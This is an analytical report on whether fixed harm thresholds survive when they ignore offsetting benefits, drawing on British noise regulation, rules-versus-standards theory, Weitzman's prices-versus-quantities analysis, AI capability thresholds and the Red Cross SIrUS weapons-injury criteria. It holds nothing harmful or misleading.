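# Fixed harm thresholds and balancing tests in technology regulation: weapons, drugs, emissions and AI

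## What fixed harm thresholds and balancing tests are

Governments can write a limit on the harm a technology does in two ways. A *fixed harm threshold* is a level of measured or predicted harm that is set in advance and applied without considering benefits at the moment of decision. A *balancing test* requires an official, a judge or a company to weigh the harm against the benefit or the cost in each case. The *offsetting benefit* is the good that people would lose if the law forbade the harmful thing, such as a cure, cheap power or a military advantage.

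Lawyers have long made a similar distinction between "rules" and "standards". *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) says that a rule attaches a determinate legal result to a triggering fact, and gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A fixed harm threshold is a rule whose triggering fact is a level of harm, or of something that stands in for harm.

### One example: noise at work

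British law on workplace noise contains both kinds of rule. The *Control of Noise at Work Regulations 2005* set three levels of exposure, in decibels averaged over the working day. At 80 decibels an employer must assess the risk, train the workers and give ear protection to anyone who asks for it. At 85 the employer must also run a programme to reduce the noise and mark out zones where ear protection is compulsory. The third level, 87, is a limit that "must not be exceeded", even if the factory makes something useful. An employer who finds a worker above it must reduce the exposure at once, find out why it happened and stop it happening again.

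Alongside these numbers, the employer has a balancing duty to eliminate the risk or reduce it as far as is "reasonably practicable", whatever the noise level. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal defined that phrase as weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not be. Most real cases fall between these two, and there is no formula for them. HSE's inspectors seldom do the weighing afresh. Instead, they compare the workplace with the "good practice" that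 HSE has worked out with employers, unions and others, so an established balancing test can come to resemble a list of fixed requirements.

The 87-decibel limit is a *prohibitive threshold*, which forbids an activity once someone crosses it. The levels at 80 and 85 are *trigger thresholds*, which add duties or require a higher level of approval but do not ban the activity. Because a trigger threshold lets the useful activity continue, the complaint that it destroys benefits is much weaker.

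Noise regulations use decibels as a *proxy* for harm, something easy to measure that stands in for it, much as a weapons treaty can use a projectile's weight or a law on AI can use the computing power used in training. Guidance for HSE's noise inspectors by Steel and Smith (2024), in *Noise*, shows how well this proxy works. By the age of 60, some 25–30% of people have a hearing loss of 25 decibels or more from ageing alone. The guidance assumes that forty years of work at 80 decibels adds nothing to that share. Forty years at 85 raises it to about 35–40%, and forty years at 92 raises it to 60–65%. The noise level therefore tracks harm quite well across a population, but it doesn't predict which workers will go deaf. It is a worse proxy for the harm from single, very loud bangs. The regulations also set a peak limit of 140 decibels for these, but Steel and Smith note that there is too little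 data to predict which peaks will injure someone.

### Three places where benefits can enter

An inspector who applies the 87-decibel limit weighs nothing. It does not follow that nobody did.

Benefits can first enter a fixed threshold when lawmakers choose the number. The British values carry out a European directive. In its October 2001 position on the draft, the Council of the European Union, where national ministers sit, defended its levels as a balance between protecting workers and sparing firms excessive costs, especially small and medium-sized firms, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Safety and health at work* (2001). A limit chosen only to protect hearing would presumably sit near 80, where the guidance assumes no added loss. Eurofound's *Agreement reached noise directive* (2002) reported that the new directive lowered the existing European limit from 90 to 87.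 Ministers kept the limit above 80 to allow for other considerations, including cost.

Exceptions and deadlines are the second way that balancing enters a fixed threshold. The British noise regulations took effect in April 2006 for most workplaces, but music and entertainment had until April 2008, and the 87-decibel limit did not apply to the crews of seagoing ships until April 2011. HSE may exempt the emergency services from the limit where it conflicts with their work, and the defence secretary may do the same for activities in the interests of national security. Each must first be satisfied that the workers' health and safety is protected as far as possible. HSE can also exempt jobs in which wearing ear protectors would be more dangerous than going without, but that exemption weighs one harm against another rather than against a benefit.

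The third way balancing enters is through the decision to enforce, which is the hardest to see from outside because the text of the law stays the same. Some safety duties in Britain are absolute and others hold only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under HSE's *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2015), inspectors apply the principle of proportionality to both, and they consider the economic impact of their action. For noise between 80 and 85 decibels, HSE's decision model may indicate a formal improvement notice where a cheap fix is available, but in the noise guidance Steel and Smith advise that a letter may be more proportionate. This discretion is limited, because the HSE policy also recognises that some risks, particularly in major-hazard industries, may be too serious to permit whatever the consequences.

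"Fixed" describes how a rule is applied, when someone compares a measurement with a number. Two limits can look identical even if rule-makers bargained over costs for years to set one and were legally required to ignore costs when setting the other. Any argument about whether fixed thresholds survive has to distinguish how a limit is applied from how it was set.

### The institutions and their vocabulary

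The law of armed conflict, the treaties and custom that bind states in war, forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, obliges its members to review new weapons for legality. In this field, the benefit weighed against harm is called *military necessity*, the legal idea that a state may use force as far as a legitimate military purpose requires and the law allows. Calling an injury "superfluous" implies a comparison with some purpose. For this reason, a British army lawyer, McClelland (2003), objected in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* that a Red Cross proposal for numeric wounding criteria supplied "only half the equation".

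The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that a new drug is safe and effective before allowing a company to sell it. Almost any drug strong enough to help will hurt some patients, so the agency ordinarily weighs benefit against risk.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pollution from sources such as power stations, factories and vehicles, under statutes that Congress based on different principles. A *health-only standard* is a limit that the agency must set on health grounds, without regard to cost. On paper, at least, this rules out the first of the three ways that cost can affect a limit. A *technology-based standard* is a limit based on what good available equipment can achieve, so it takes feasibility into account from the start.

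AI developers do much of the measuring themselves, testing their models for dangerous abilities such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires safeguards, review or a halt. A *red line* is a stricter, prohibitive threshold for AI, meant to hold whatever the benefits. Companies' own thresholds mostly begin as triggers, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A model that reaches the stated ability gets closer assessment and more safeguards, and the developer then decides whether to train it further or release it.

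That second judgement needs a baseline. A developer can measure the danger against a standard fixed at some past date, or it can consider only *marginal risk*, the risk a product adds to what already exists, including rivals' products. The Frontier Model Forum observed that a fixed baseline can handicap a careful developer whose rivals are careless, while a marginal one allows "risk creep", in which many small additions accumulate without any of them crossing a line. In the same report, the Forum listed how to weigh benefits against harms as unfinished work that developers could not settle alone.

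### Four outcomes

A proposed or existing threshold can end up in one of four classes:

1. *Rejected in drafting*. Somebody proposed the number and it never became binding.
2. *Repealed*. It was binding, and then a legislature, a court or the body that wrote it took it away.
3. *Softened*. It is still there, but it now allows harm that it used to forbid, and the reason was cost or benefit.
4. *Kept*. It still forbids at least what it forbade at the start.

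Distinguishing the last two requires a test, because few rules stay unchanged for decades. A threshold has been softened if something it forbade on the day it took full effect would be lawful now because someone raised the number, added an exception, postponed a deadline, turned the ban into a trigger or announced a policy of not enforcing it. Exceptions that existed from the beginning do not count, because they were part of the original bargain. One inspector's leniency does not count either, but a standing policy of leniency does. A threshold that regulators relax because the hazard turned out smaller than they had thought belongs under "kept", because the estimate of harm changed and nobody traded harm for benefit.

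By this test the European noise limit counts as kept, because it was tightened from 90 to 87 and the delayed start dates for musicians and sailors were introduced with the new limit. During drafting, however, the Council deleted a further "threshold level" that the European Commission had originally proposed.

Marginal risk is somewhat hard to fit into this scheme. If a company's limit applies only to added risk, a competitor's reckless release can cause the limit to allow something it ruled out last year, even though its wording hasn't changed. The most consistent approach is to apply the rule for exceptions. A threshold that had a marginal-risk clause from the start stays in the "kept" class, and adding the clause later counts as softening. But a "kept" threshold then offers less protection than the label suggests.

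### The claim, and the trouble with testing it

This report tests the claim that fixed harm thresholds fail when they leave out offsetting benefits. On this view, drafters reject such thresholds, legislatures or courts remove them, or officials relax them until they account for the benefits. The thresholds that last are those that already accounted for the benefits or restricted little of value.

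The claim is plausible, but it is easy to protect from counterexamples. Because benefits can enter in three ways, a defender faced with a threshold that has lasted fifty years can nearly always find an exemption and say that it explains why the threshold lasted. The claim is useful only if it could be shown to be wrong. The strongest counterexample would be a prohibitive threshold that has lasted a long time despite ruling out a large benefit, with all three ways closed or nearly closed.

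Its main weakness is that failures are more likely to be noticed than successes. A threshold that fails leads to hearings, judgments and angry articles, while one that works leaves little record beyond a number in a schedule. An employer who can meet the noise limit with earmuffs, for example, has little reason to go to court over it. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas described the same distortion for weapons and other strategic technologies in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), writing that failures of arms control are well remembered while technologies that states decided not to build get little attention. The cases examined here are not a random sample either, since they all left a record, often because somebody fought over them.

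Political scientists call the problem selection on the dependent variable, which happens when a researcher picks cases because they had the outcome that needs explaining. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known and respected studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

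Most of the bias probably runs against thresholds. But some people must have decided against proposing numeric limits because they could see that they would lose, and those failures are as invisible as the quiet successes.

Balancing tests fail too. In the late 1990s, Montana told motorists to drive at a "reasonable and proper" speed, with no numeric daytime limit. The legislature rejected a speed limit bill in 1997, a year with 265 road deaths, the most since the early 1980s. In December 1998, the state's supreme court struck down the "reasonable and proper" rule as unconstitutionally vague. By 1999, when Deseret News published *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*, interstate highways had a limit of 75 miles per hour, day and night. Anyone classifying the numeric limit in 1997 would have listed it as "rejected in drafting", although it was law two years later.

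## Economic and legal theory: when ignoring benefits is a mistake

Montana replaced a vague balancing test with a number. Economists and legal theorists have asked when lawmakers should settle the answer in advance like this and when an official should weigh each case. Much of their work is about when the decision should be made, and less of it addresses whether the number may leave out benefits.

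### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying it

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the law professor Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards, when there is a case to settle. Writing a rule takes a lot of work because lawmakers must study the problem in advance, including cases that may never arise. A standard takes a lot of work to apply, since everyone who wants to obey it must guess what an official will later find reasonable, and the official must then study the problem too.

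The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends on how often the question comes up. If a rule costs £100,000 more to write than a standard but saves £50 per case, it recovers the extra cost after 2,000 cases. A rule suits noise at work, since thousands of employers face much the same question and one body of research on hearing loss can settle most cases. A rule does not suit a chemical plant that is the first of its kind, because the research would serve a single case.

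Kaplow separated this question of timing from the question of how simple a law should be. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like, although people tend to think of rules as crude and standards as closely fitted. A speed limit, for example, could vary with the road, the weather and the hour. A fixed harm threshold is both set in advance and simple, and it leaves out benefits only because it is simple. Lawmakers who want cheap enforcement can weigh the benefits once, during drafting, and build the result into the number, as European ministers did with noise. The saving Kaplow described is therefore a good reason to stop inspectors reopening the question of benefits in every factory, but not a reason for a legislature to ignore benefits when it chooses the number.

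### Accepting a rule's errors

Saving money is a fairly weak defence of a limit that forbids something valuable. The legal philosopher Schauer (1991) gave a stronger one in *Rules and the Rule of Law*. He admitted that rules get cases wrong. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless seventeen-year-olds onto it. Someone with the power to make exceptions could correct both errors but would also make new ones, and a rule's errors are worth accepting if they do less damage than the errors it prevents.

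Schauer compared a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions with one that makes ten. He saw nothing immoral in preferring the first, even though each of its six mistakes may look like an injustice that someone could easily have corrected. He likened abandoning a rule because of one visible injustice to throwing a double six and concluding that twelve comes up more often than seven.

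It matters who has the authority to make a decision, as well as whether the decision is accurate. Schauer imagined a police officer who reasonably concludes that secretly recording a suspect without the required court order would be best. Schauer would still have been reluctant to allow it, because the authority to make new exceptions belonged to somebody else. By the same reasoning, a noise inspector may be right that a factory's benefits outweigh the harm it does and still lack the authority to act on that view.

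Schauer thought that whether rules are good depends on which officials, in which country and period, would otherwise do the judging, and he had some sympathy for the view that people overestimate officials' errors. Some legal philosophers object that a judge must never bring about an unjust result. Schauer replied that the same principle would let police officers and intelligence agents follow their own consciences, which made him and many others uncomfortable.

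In his description of American law, officials normally follow a rule without reconsidering the reasons for it, but they set it aside when the result is obviously and badly wrong. He suggested that letting judges revise rules might be a necessary "pressure-release valve" where the results would otherwise be too unjust or silly for a society to tolerate. That comes close to predicting that a threshold will not last if it regularly produces absurd results and nobody has the power to correct them.

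### What a judge's mistakes cost

Counting mistakes is not enough, because some cost far more than others. Take a regulator that has drawn a harm line and must decide what to do with the products beyond it. It can bar them all or judge them one by one. Suppose that a good product is worth +28 to society, after subtracting the harm it does, and a bad one −7. The judge passes all the good products and, wrongly, half of the bad ones. If *p* is the share of products that are good, judging yields on average, for each product,

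28*p* − 0.5 × 7 × (1 − *p*)

and barring everything yields zero. Judging wins if *p* is above 3.5/31.5, or about 11%. This judge misses half of the bad products and is still worth having unless about nine products in ten are bad.

Now suppose the harm from a bad product is 995 and nothing else changes. Judging does better than a ban only if *p* is above 497.5/525.5, or about 95%. With equal numbers of good and bad products, the judge would have to catch more than 97% of the bad ones to beat a ban.

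In general, if a good product is worth *G*, a bad one causes a loss of *L*, and the judge lets through a share *e* of bad products, the break-even share of good products is *eL*/(*G* + *eL*). Ignoring benefits is a mistake when *eL* is small and a fair number of the forbidden products are good. It can be the right policy when one wrong approval would wipe out the value of dozens of right ones.

Kaplow's costs can be included in the same calculation. If 20% of the products are good and a bad one causes a loss of 7, judging each product yields an average gain of 2.8, so a review is not worthwhile if it costs more than that.

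The regulator's choice of measurement also affects *p*. If the measurement picks out dangerous products and little else, few good products will exceed the threshold. By contrast, many medicines worth having may exceed a harm threshold.

### Steeply rising harm

A regulator can control the amount of pollution without approving or banning anything. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Weitzman asked whether a regulator should order a fixed amount of something or set a price and let firms choose the amount. For pollution, the choice is between an emission limit and a tax. If the regulator knows everything, the choice makes no difference, because for any limit, some tax would produce the same result. The results can differ when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost. A limit fixes the amount of pollution whatever the cost, while a tax fixes the price, so firms clean up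 less if doing so proves expensive.

Weitzman worked with the desirable good, so *q* is an amount of clean air, *B*(*q*) is its benefit and *C*(*q*) is the cost of producing it. That cost corresponds to the offsetting benefit of pollution: what people would have to give up to be rid of it. The advantage of a price over a fixed quantity, written Δ, is approximately

Δ ≈ σ²(*B*'' + *C*'') / (2*C*''²)

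The symbols have these meanings:

- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of clean air.
- *C*'' is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the air gets cleaner. It is positive.
- *B*'' is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes as the air gets cleaner. It is negative, because people gain more from the first improvement to filthy air than from the last improvement to air that is nearly clean.

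A positive Δ favours the tax and a negative Δ favours the limit.

The formula for Δ adds a gain and a loss. If marginal cost turns out higher than the regulator expected by an amount *a*, firms under a tax produce *a*/*C*'' less clean air than planned. Letting output respond to costs saves σ²/(2*C*'') on average. But the air is then sometimes dirtier and sometimes cleaner than planned, and the added harm when it is dirtier outweighs the added benefit when it is cleaner. The average effect is σ²*B*''/(2*C*''²), which is negative. With σ² = 4 and *C*'' = 2, a gentle *B*'' of −1 makes Δ equal to 0.5, so the tax does slightly better than the limit. If *B*'' is a steep −10, Δ is −4 and the limit does much better.

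In the second case, each extra unit of pollution does much more damage than the one before. The value of each further improvement then falls sharply as the air gets cleaner, so *B*'' is a large negative number. Weitzman's examples were a river at the point where pollution just makes it unfit for swimming, and a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few flights would be a disaster and any extra would be useless, so it is better to order the number needed than to set a price and let that determine how many aircraft are supplied.

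He also noticed that the price does disastrously badly if benefits curve very sharply or marginal cost is nearly flat, but outperforms the fixed quantity by a comparable amount only in a rare combination of circumstances. A planner who knows neither curve well may therefore prefer the fixed quantity as the safer choice. Having many firms with unrelated costs favors the price, because a tax leaves most of the cleanup to those that can do it cheaply.

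Balancing tests are only partly analogous to taxes. A balancing test requires an official to assess a firm's costs using information from the firm, which may be misleading. A tax avoids this because the firm knows its own costs and decides whether to clean up or pay. More important, the regulator in Weitzman's analysis sets the fixed quantity where the expected benefit of one more unit of clean air equals the expected cost, so the quantity already accounts for offsetting benefits. His result supports keeping to a number while costs fluctuate, but not choosing that number on health grounds alone. It does apply to balancing tests in one respect, which is that letting harm vary with cost is useful where harm rises gently and dangerous where it rises steeply.

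### When the company knows more than the regulator

In the worked example, the regulator knew what a good product was worth. In practice, it often relies on the company that wants to sell the product for that information. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) examined this problem in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* by dropping Kaplow's assumption that everyone knows the cost of compliance. A firm that exaggerates this cost is in effect overstating the benefit that a strict limit would destroy.

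The main illustration is a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold as protection against losses. In a numerical version of the model, the public gains 0.5 from each firm that takes the careful course. Care costs some firms 0.1 and others 1, and only the firm knows which kind it is. Under a rule, the regulator sets one requirement in advance, using its best guess about the mix of firms. Under a standard, it waits to see what firms do and then sets one requirement for all of them, without judging each firm separately. A firm that guessed wrong pays 0.05 to adjust.

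If there are many small firms, no single firm can affect the result. The low-cost firms can take care from the start while the high-cost firms wait, and the regulator learns the true mix from what they do. When every mix is equally likely beforehand, the best rule yields an average gain of zero, because the regulator expects strictness to cost slightly more than it is worth. The standard yields an average gain of 0.076. Its advantage grows as the regulator becomes less certain about the mix, as long as adjustment costs stay low.

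A single large firm can manipulate the standard. If adjustment is expensive, the firm takes no care because it knows a welfare-minded regulator will not order a change that now costs more than it is worth. The threat of a strict standard is not credible, and a rule announced in advance does better if the firm's costs are probably low. At intermediate adjustment costs, though, the standard can work better than a rule even with a single firm. Kotowski and colleagues thought a hybrid might often be preferable, with a rule to exclude the worst options and a standard to govern the rest. Some three-band risk schemes follow a similar pattern.

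Companies also exaggerate while lawmakers are choosing the number, which weakens this argument for fixed lines. Kotowski and colleagues called rules "immune" to posturing, but in their model a public-spirited regulator picks the rule before the firms act. Weitzman had already pointed out that producers have an incentive to distort the facts at the planning stage under both price and quantity controls. A fixed line moves the lobbying earlier, though it may then happen only once. Weitzman also suggested that an agency with flexible control over prices might be more likely to give in to special interests than a legislature setting quantities.

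Suppose that companies in the worked example exaggerate so persuasively that the judge passes every bad product. Where the harm from a bad product is 7, the share of products that must be good for the judge to do better than a ban rises from 11% to 20%. Where the harm is 995, the effect depends on how good the judge would otherwise have been. For a judge who would have passed only 1% of bad products, the required share rises from 26% to 97%. Exaggeration therefore strengthens the case for a fixed line most where the harm is severe and an honest review would have worked well.

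### Irreversible harm

A regulator that approves a bad product can sometimes withdraw it. Suppose the loss of 7 in the example is one year's harm, after which the regulator notices its mistake and withdraws the product. If the harm instead recurs every year forever, its present value at a 5% discount rate is 140. A good product is still worth 28 in total, so the break-even share rises from 11% to 71%.

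Permanent harm also makes waiting valuable. Suppose that 60% of products are good, a bad one does permanent damage of 995, and another year of testing would show which products are good. If regulators already knew, approving the good ones today would yield 16.8 per product under review. Approving them a year later yields 16.0 at the same discount rate. Banning the products during testing therefore reduces the yield by 0.8 per product, but avoids the risk of losing 995 on a bad one.

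But this argument supports only a temporary ban. Once the tests are complete, the regulator has the information it was waiting for, and keeping the ban requires another reason. Lost benefits can also be permanent, as when a patient dies before regulators approve a drug that would have helped. Irreversibility also affects how individual firms behave, which led Baldursson and von der Fehr (2004) to re-examine Weitzman's comparison of taxes and quotas with irreversibility included. The argument for a fixed threshold is strongest where the harm is permanent and people can still have the benefit later.

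### Competition between regulated companies

Two hypothetical companies must each decide whether to cross a harm threshold. If both stay below it, each earns 10. If one crosses alone, it earns 14 and the other earns 3. If both cross, each earns 5 and the public bears the harm. Each company earns more by crossing whatever the other does, so both cross and earn 5 instead of the 10 they would have earned if the threshold had bound them both.

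A balancing test may not solve this, even if the official applying it is honest. If the official considers only the risk a product adds beyond that of rivals' products, the second company can win approval because the first has already done most of the damage. The first can then use the second's product to justify its next one. AI developers make a version of this argument about models that rivals may release anyway. A fixed limit on total harm stops the sequence because it applies regardless of what rivals do.

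The line works only if it binds every serious competitor. A company that holds back alone earns 3 instead of 5, and the public may suffer much the same harm from its rival. Competition is also a reason for a common rule, but not for one that ignores benefits, because an authority that weighed the total harm of both products against their total benefit would avoid the trap too. The remaining advantage of a plain number is that companies can more easily check that the authority is as strict with their rivals as with them. Weitzman noted a related advantage in pollution control, where an inspector can far more easily confirm that a mine has installed the required equipment than measure what seeps into the ground.

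### Conditions under which a fixed threshold should last

Theory can show which kind of rule is better without predicting which kind governments will adopt. Kotowski and colleagues assumed a regulator that maximises everyone's welfare, but acknowledged that political pressure or industry capture could change its aims. Governments may abandon a good threshold because it hurts one well-organised industry while the people it protects are scattered. They may also keep a bad one because patients never learn about the drug it denied them.

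Predicting survival requires a further assumption, that the losses a rule causes create pressure to change it and that larger losses create more pressure. If that is roughly right, a prohibitive threshold should be more likely to last under these conditions:

1. Little of value lies beyond the line, or adequate substitutes are available when the limit takes effect.
2. Harm rises steeply beyond the line, or one wrong approval could cost many times what a good product is worth.
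3. Cases are numerous and similar, and a cheap measurement tracks the harm well.
4. Officials cannot check claims about benefits, for example because one or two large companies hold the evidence.
5. The harm is permanent, and people can have the lost benefit later. If new evidence removes the fear of permanent harm, the threshold should soften.
6. The line binds every serious competitor.

Schauer's release valve suggests a seventh condition, a narrow power to set the limit aside in extreme cases. This power needs to be treated cautiously as evidence, because a threshold that lasts only through its constant use is barely fixed.

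A fair test has to judge these conditions by what people knew when the threshold took effect, since substitutes are easy to find in hindsight. The first two should matter most, because they describe how much good a ban destroys and how much harm it prevents. A decades-long ban on something mildly harmful, valuable and hard to replace would count against the theory, as would the early repeal of a ban on something catastrophic that everyone already had a substitute for.

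## Negotiating record: why states rejected numeric injury limits for weapons

From 1996 to 2001, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the treaties on the conduct of war, tried to give weapons lawyers a measurable standard for deciding when a weapon is too cruel to use. It proposed medical criteria, some of them numeric, but governments rejected them. Their main stated reason was that a limit based on injury alone ignores the military purpose the injury serves.

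### The rule against unnecessary suffering

The ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering is one of the few rules in the law of armed conflict that protect soldiers from the enemy's weapons. Its reasoning goes back to an 1868 declaration that banned small explosive bullets. The signatories declared that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do this. By this reasoning, a weapon goes too far if it uselessly worsens the suffering of disabled men or makes their death inevitable. The Hague Regulations of 1899 turned this reasoning into a general rule, and Additional Protocol I restated the rule in 1977.

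Lawyers have had trouble saying what the rule forbids. In *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* (1994), Meyrowitz asked what purpose an injury should be judged against to decide whether it is superfluous. A purpose as broad as winning the war would justify almost any injury, and Meyrowitz noted that international law had abandoned the "object of war" as a standard because belligerents could stretch its meaning indefinitely. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave a narrower definition in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It described unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives" (quoted in Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, *New wars, new weapons*, 2002).

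That definition compares the harm a weapon does with the harm its purpose requires. Suppose that weapon A kills 30% of the soldiers it hits, and no less deadly weapon can do its job. Weapon B kills 10%, but a commander could get the same result with a weapon that kills 2%. Only B does more harm than its purpose requires, but a fixed limit of 20% would forbid A and allow B.

### From hospital records to four criteria

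In March 1996 an ICRC symposium in Montreux concluded that doctors should help define, in objective terms, which weapons cause superfluous injury. The meeting led to the SIrUS Project, named after the treaty phrase "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". In 1997 the ICRC published the report of the project's expert group, most of whom were health professionals. Robin Coupland, an ICRC surgeon, edited the report.

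The group wanted lawyers to consider what a weapon does to people before they considered how it works. Treaties that describe a technology are easy to get around. In 1899, for example, states banned bullets that flatten in the body. But Coupland's *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998) points out that a manufacturer can produce wounds just as large by giving a lawful bullet a higher velocity. The paper also separates the effects of a weapon's design from the effects of its use, and the criteria covered only the effects of design. A rifle bullet can deposit up to 2,500 joules in the body because of its design, but whether it hits a leg or a head usually depends on the person firing.

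For evidence, the group used the ICRC's database of 26,636 people wounded in war, together with military medical publications. It looked for what bullets, shells, bombs and grenades had in common over fifty years of fighting, and it proposed to treat effects outside that pattern as superfluous. A weapon would meet the definition if its design foreseeably caused any one of the following:

1. A specific disease, an abnormal physical or psychological state, or a permanent disability or disfigurement specific to the weapon.
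2. Death in the field for more than 25% of those hit, or death in hospital for more than 5% of those who got there.
3. Grade 3 wounds, the largest on the Red Cross's three-grade scale.
4. Effects that doctors have no recognised and proven way to treat.

Of every 100 soldiers hit by a weapon exactly at both mortality limits, 25 would die in the field and about four of the other 75 in hospital.

The group set these limits just above the effects of ordinary weapons. In its data, ordinary weapons killed at most 22% of victims in the field, three percentage points below the limit. The 5% hospital limit was barely above the rates for fragments and bullets. In Coupland's figures for patients who reached ICRC hospitals within 24 hours of injury, 4.0% of those hit by fragments died, as did 4.6% of those hit by bullets and 18.6% of those with burns. The bullet figure is based on 124 deaths among 2,706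 patients and has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so the true rate for ordinary bullets could have been above the limit.

Wound size raised a similar difficulty. Coupland wrote that fewer than 10% of wounds from conventional weapons are grade 3, but the figure for bullets was 9.9%, with a confidence interval reaching 10.7%. The third criterion itself gave no percentage, so a strict reader could have applied it to every rifle.

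A baseline like this identifies unusual injuries, which may or may not be unnecessary. The SIrUS numbers did include a rough allowance for military benefit, because armies keep the weapons they find useful and a limit set just above existing practice permits most of them. But nobody had weighed the usefulness of any particular weapon to arrive at the numbers.

### The case for the criteria

Supporters of the project could point out that the criteria matched the law that states had already made. Coupland applied them to existing weapons, with these results:

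| Weapon | Criteria met | Criteria possibly met |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 1 | 2 and 4 |
| Exploding bullets | 2 and 3 | – |
| Expanding ("dum-dum") bullets | 3 | 2 |
| Blinding lasers | 1 and 4 | – |
| Buried anti-personnel mines | 1, 2 and 3 | – |
| Burning weapons | 2 | 1 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1, 2 and 4 | – |

By 1995 states had agreed to ban everything in the first four rows. The ICRC argued that they might have done so sooner and more rationally if they had had the criteria, since bans had usually depended on public disgust at a particular weapon.

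The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts knew which weapons were illegal when they wrote the criteria. Coupland explained that the third criterion was needed for weapons that simply inflict large wounds, such as exploding and expanding bullets. A harder test would be to apply the criteria to a weapon that the drafters of the old treaties did not have in mind.

The "non-lethal" weapons armies were developing in the 1990s provide one. The first criterion would cover a device designed to disorientate soldiers, calm them or cause seizures, even if more soldiers survived it than would survive rifle fire. Under the court's definition, such a weapon might well be the less harmful way to reach the same objective. Coupland replied that armies would use it alongside ordinary weapons, making dazed soldiers easier to kill, and that nobody could control the dose of a chemical agent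 on a battlefield. Both are good reasons for suspicion, but the first concerns how an army uses the weapon, which the criteria were supposed to leave out.

The World Medical Association's *WMA Resolution on The SIrUS Project* (October 1998) called on national medical associations to endorse the project. By April 1999, thirteen of them had done so, along with sixteen other medical institutions. The resolution also stated that, from a medical point of view, no injury or suffering inflicted by weapons is acceptable as "necessary". A doctor can coherently hold that position, but the legal rule assumes that some suffering in war is necessary. The association rescinded the resolution in 2008.

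### The ICRC adds military utility

Coupland, the project's editor, had made an exception for military necessity three years before the meeting at which governments complained that it was missing. A weapon that can disable a tank or a ship has to be very destructive, and many of the crew may die. The mortality criterion seems to apply to such weapons, but Coupland wrote that it could not be decisive because armies need them.

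The ICRC then included the idea in its official proposals. It consulted government experts in May 1999 and that autumn put a revised procedure to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where states sit alongside the Red Cross organisations. The procedure listed much the same effects as the original criteria but replaced the percentages for deaths with virtually inevitable death in the field or a high death rate in hospital. A state reviewing a weapon would first establish whether its design caused any of the listed effects. If it did, the state would weigh the weapon's military utility against those effects and ask whether another lawful means could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

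After this change, a weapon with one of the listed effects would have had to go through a balancing test much like the court's definition. The criteria now triggered that test rather than setting a prohibitive threshold, if they had ever set one. A state could still have approved an exceptionally deadly weapon after explaining why nothing less harmful would do.

### The meeting of January 2001

Experts from twenty states, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Israel, met at Jongny-sur-Vevey, Switzerland, at the end of January 2001 (Daoust, 2001, *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project*). They worked from a document the ICRC had issued in January 2000, after the conference.

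According to McClelland, the legal objection caused the most unease. It held that the criteria ignored the need to balance medical factors against the military necessity of using a particular weapon, and that nobody can say which injuries are superfluous until someone has decided what is militarily necessary. The objection is logically right, because a mortality rate alone cannot show that a death served no purpose.

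The objection is odd for 2001, though, because the ICRC had added a weighing of military utility in 1999. McClelland describes only the four criteria, not the added step, so the experts may have been criticising the original version. Or perhaps they doubted that the weighing would be fair. A weapon that met a criterion would have entered its review already associated with superfluous injury, and the government that wanted it would have had to rebut that association.

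The medical objections are harder to reconstruct, because McClelland says only that critics attacked the Red Cross wound classification on the basis of the project's data. They may have argued that ordinary rifles came too close to the limits, given the figures for bullets. The limits would also be hard to apply to new weapons. A noise inspector can measure sound with a meter, but a new weapon has no casualties to count, so a reviewer would have to forecast how many soldiers it would kill in the field. Laboratories can test wound size in advance, but hospital deaths are harder to predict because they depend on the hospital as well as the weapon.

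A third complaint was about who should have the authority to judge weapons. W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer who represented his government in these negotiations, gave his personal view at an arms industry symposium that August. He said the project had tried to "wrest responsibility" for judging weapons away from governments, which the United States and others thought was outside the ICRC's mandate (Parks 2001, *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms*). Even a perfect balancing test would have met the same resistance if the ICRC had applied it, because this objection didn't depend on whether the criteria counted benefits.

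### Stated reasons and real ones

Negotiating records preserve the reasons that officials were willing to give one another. An official can respectably tell a room of lawyers and surgeons that a proposed test omits military necessity, but not that their government wants to keep its weapons, even when that is true.

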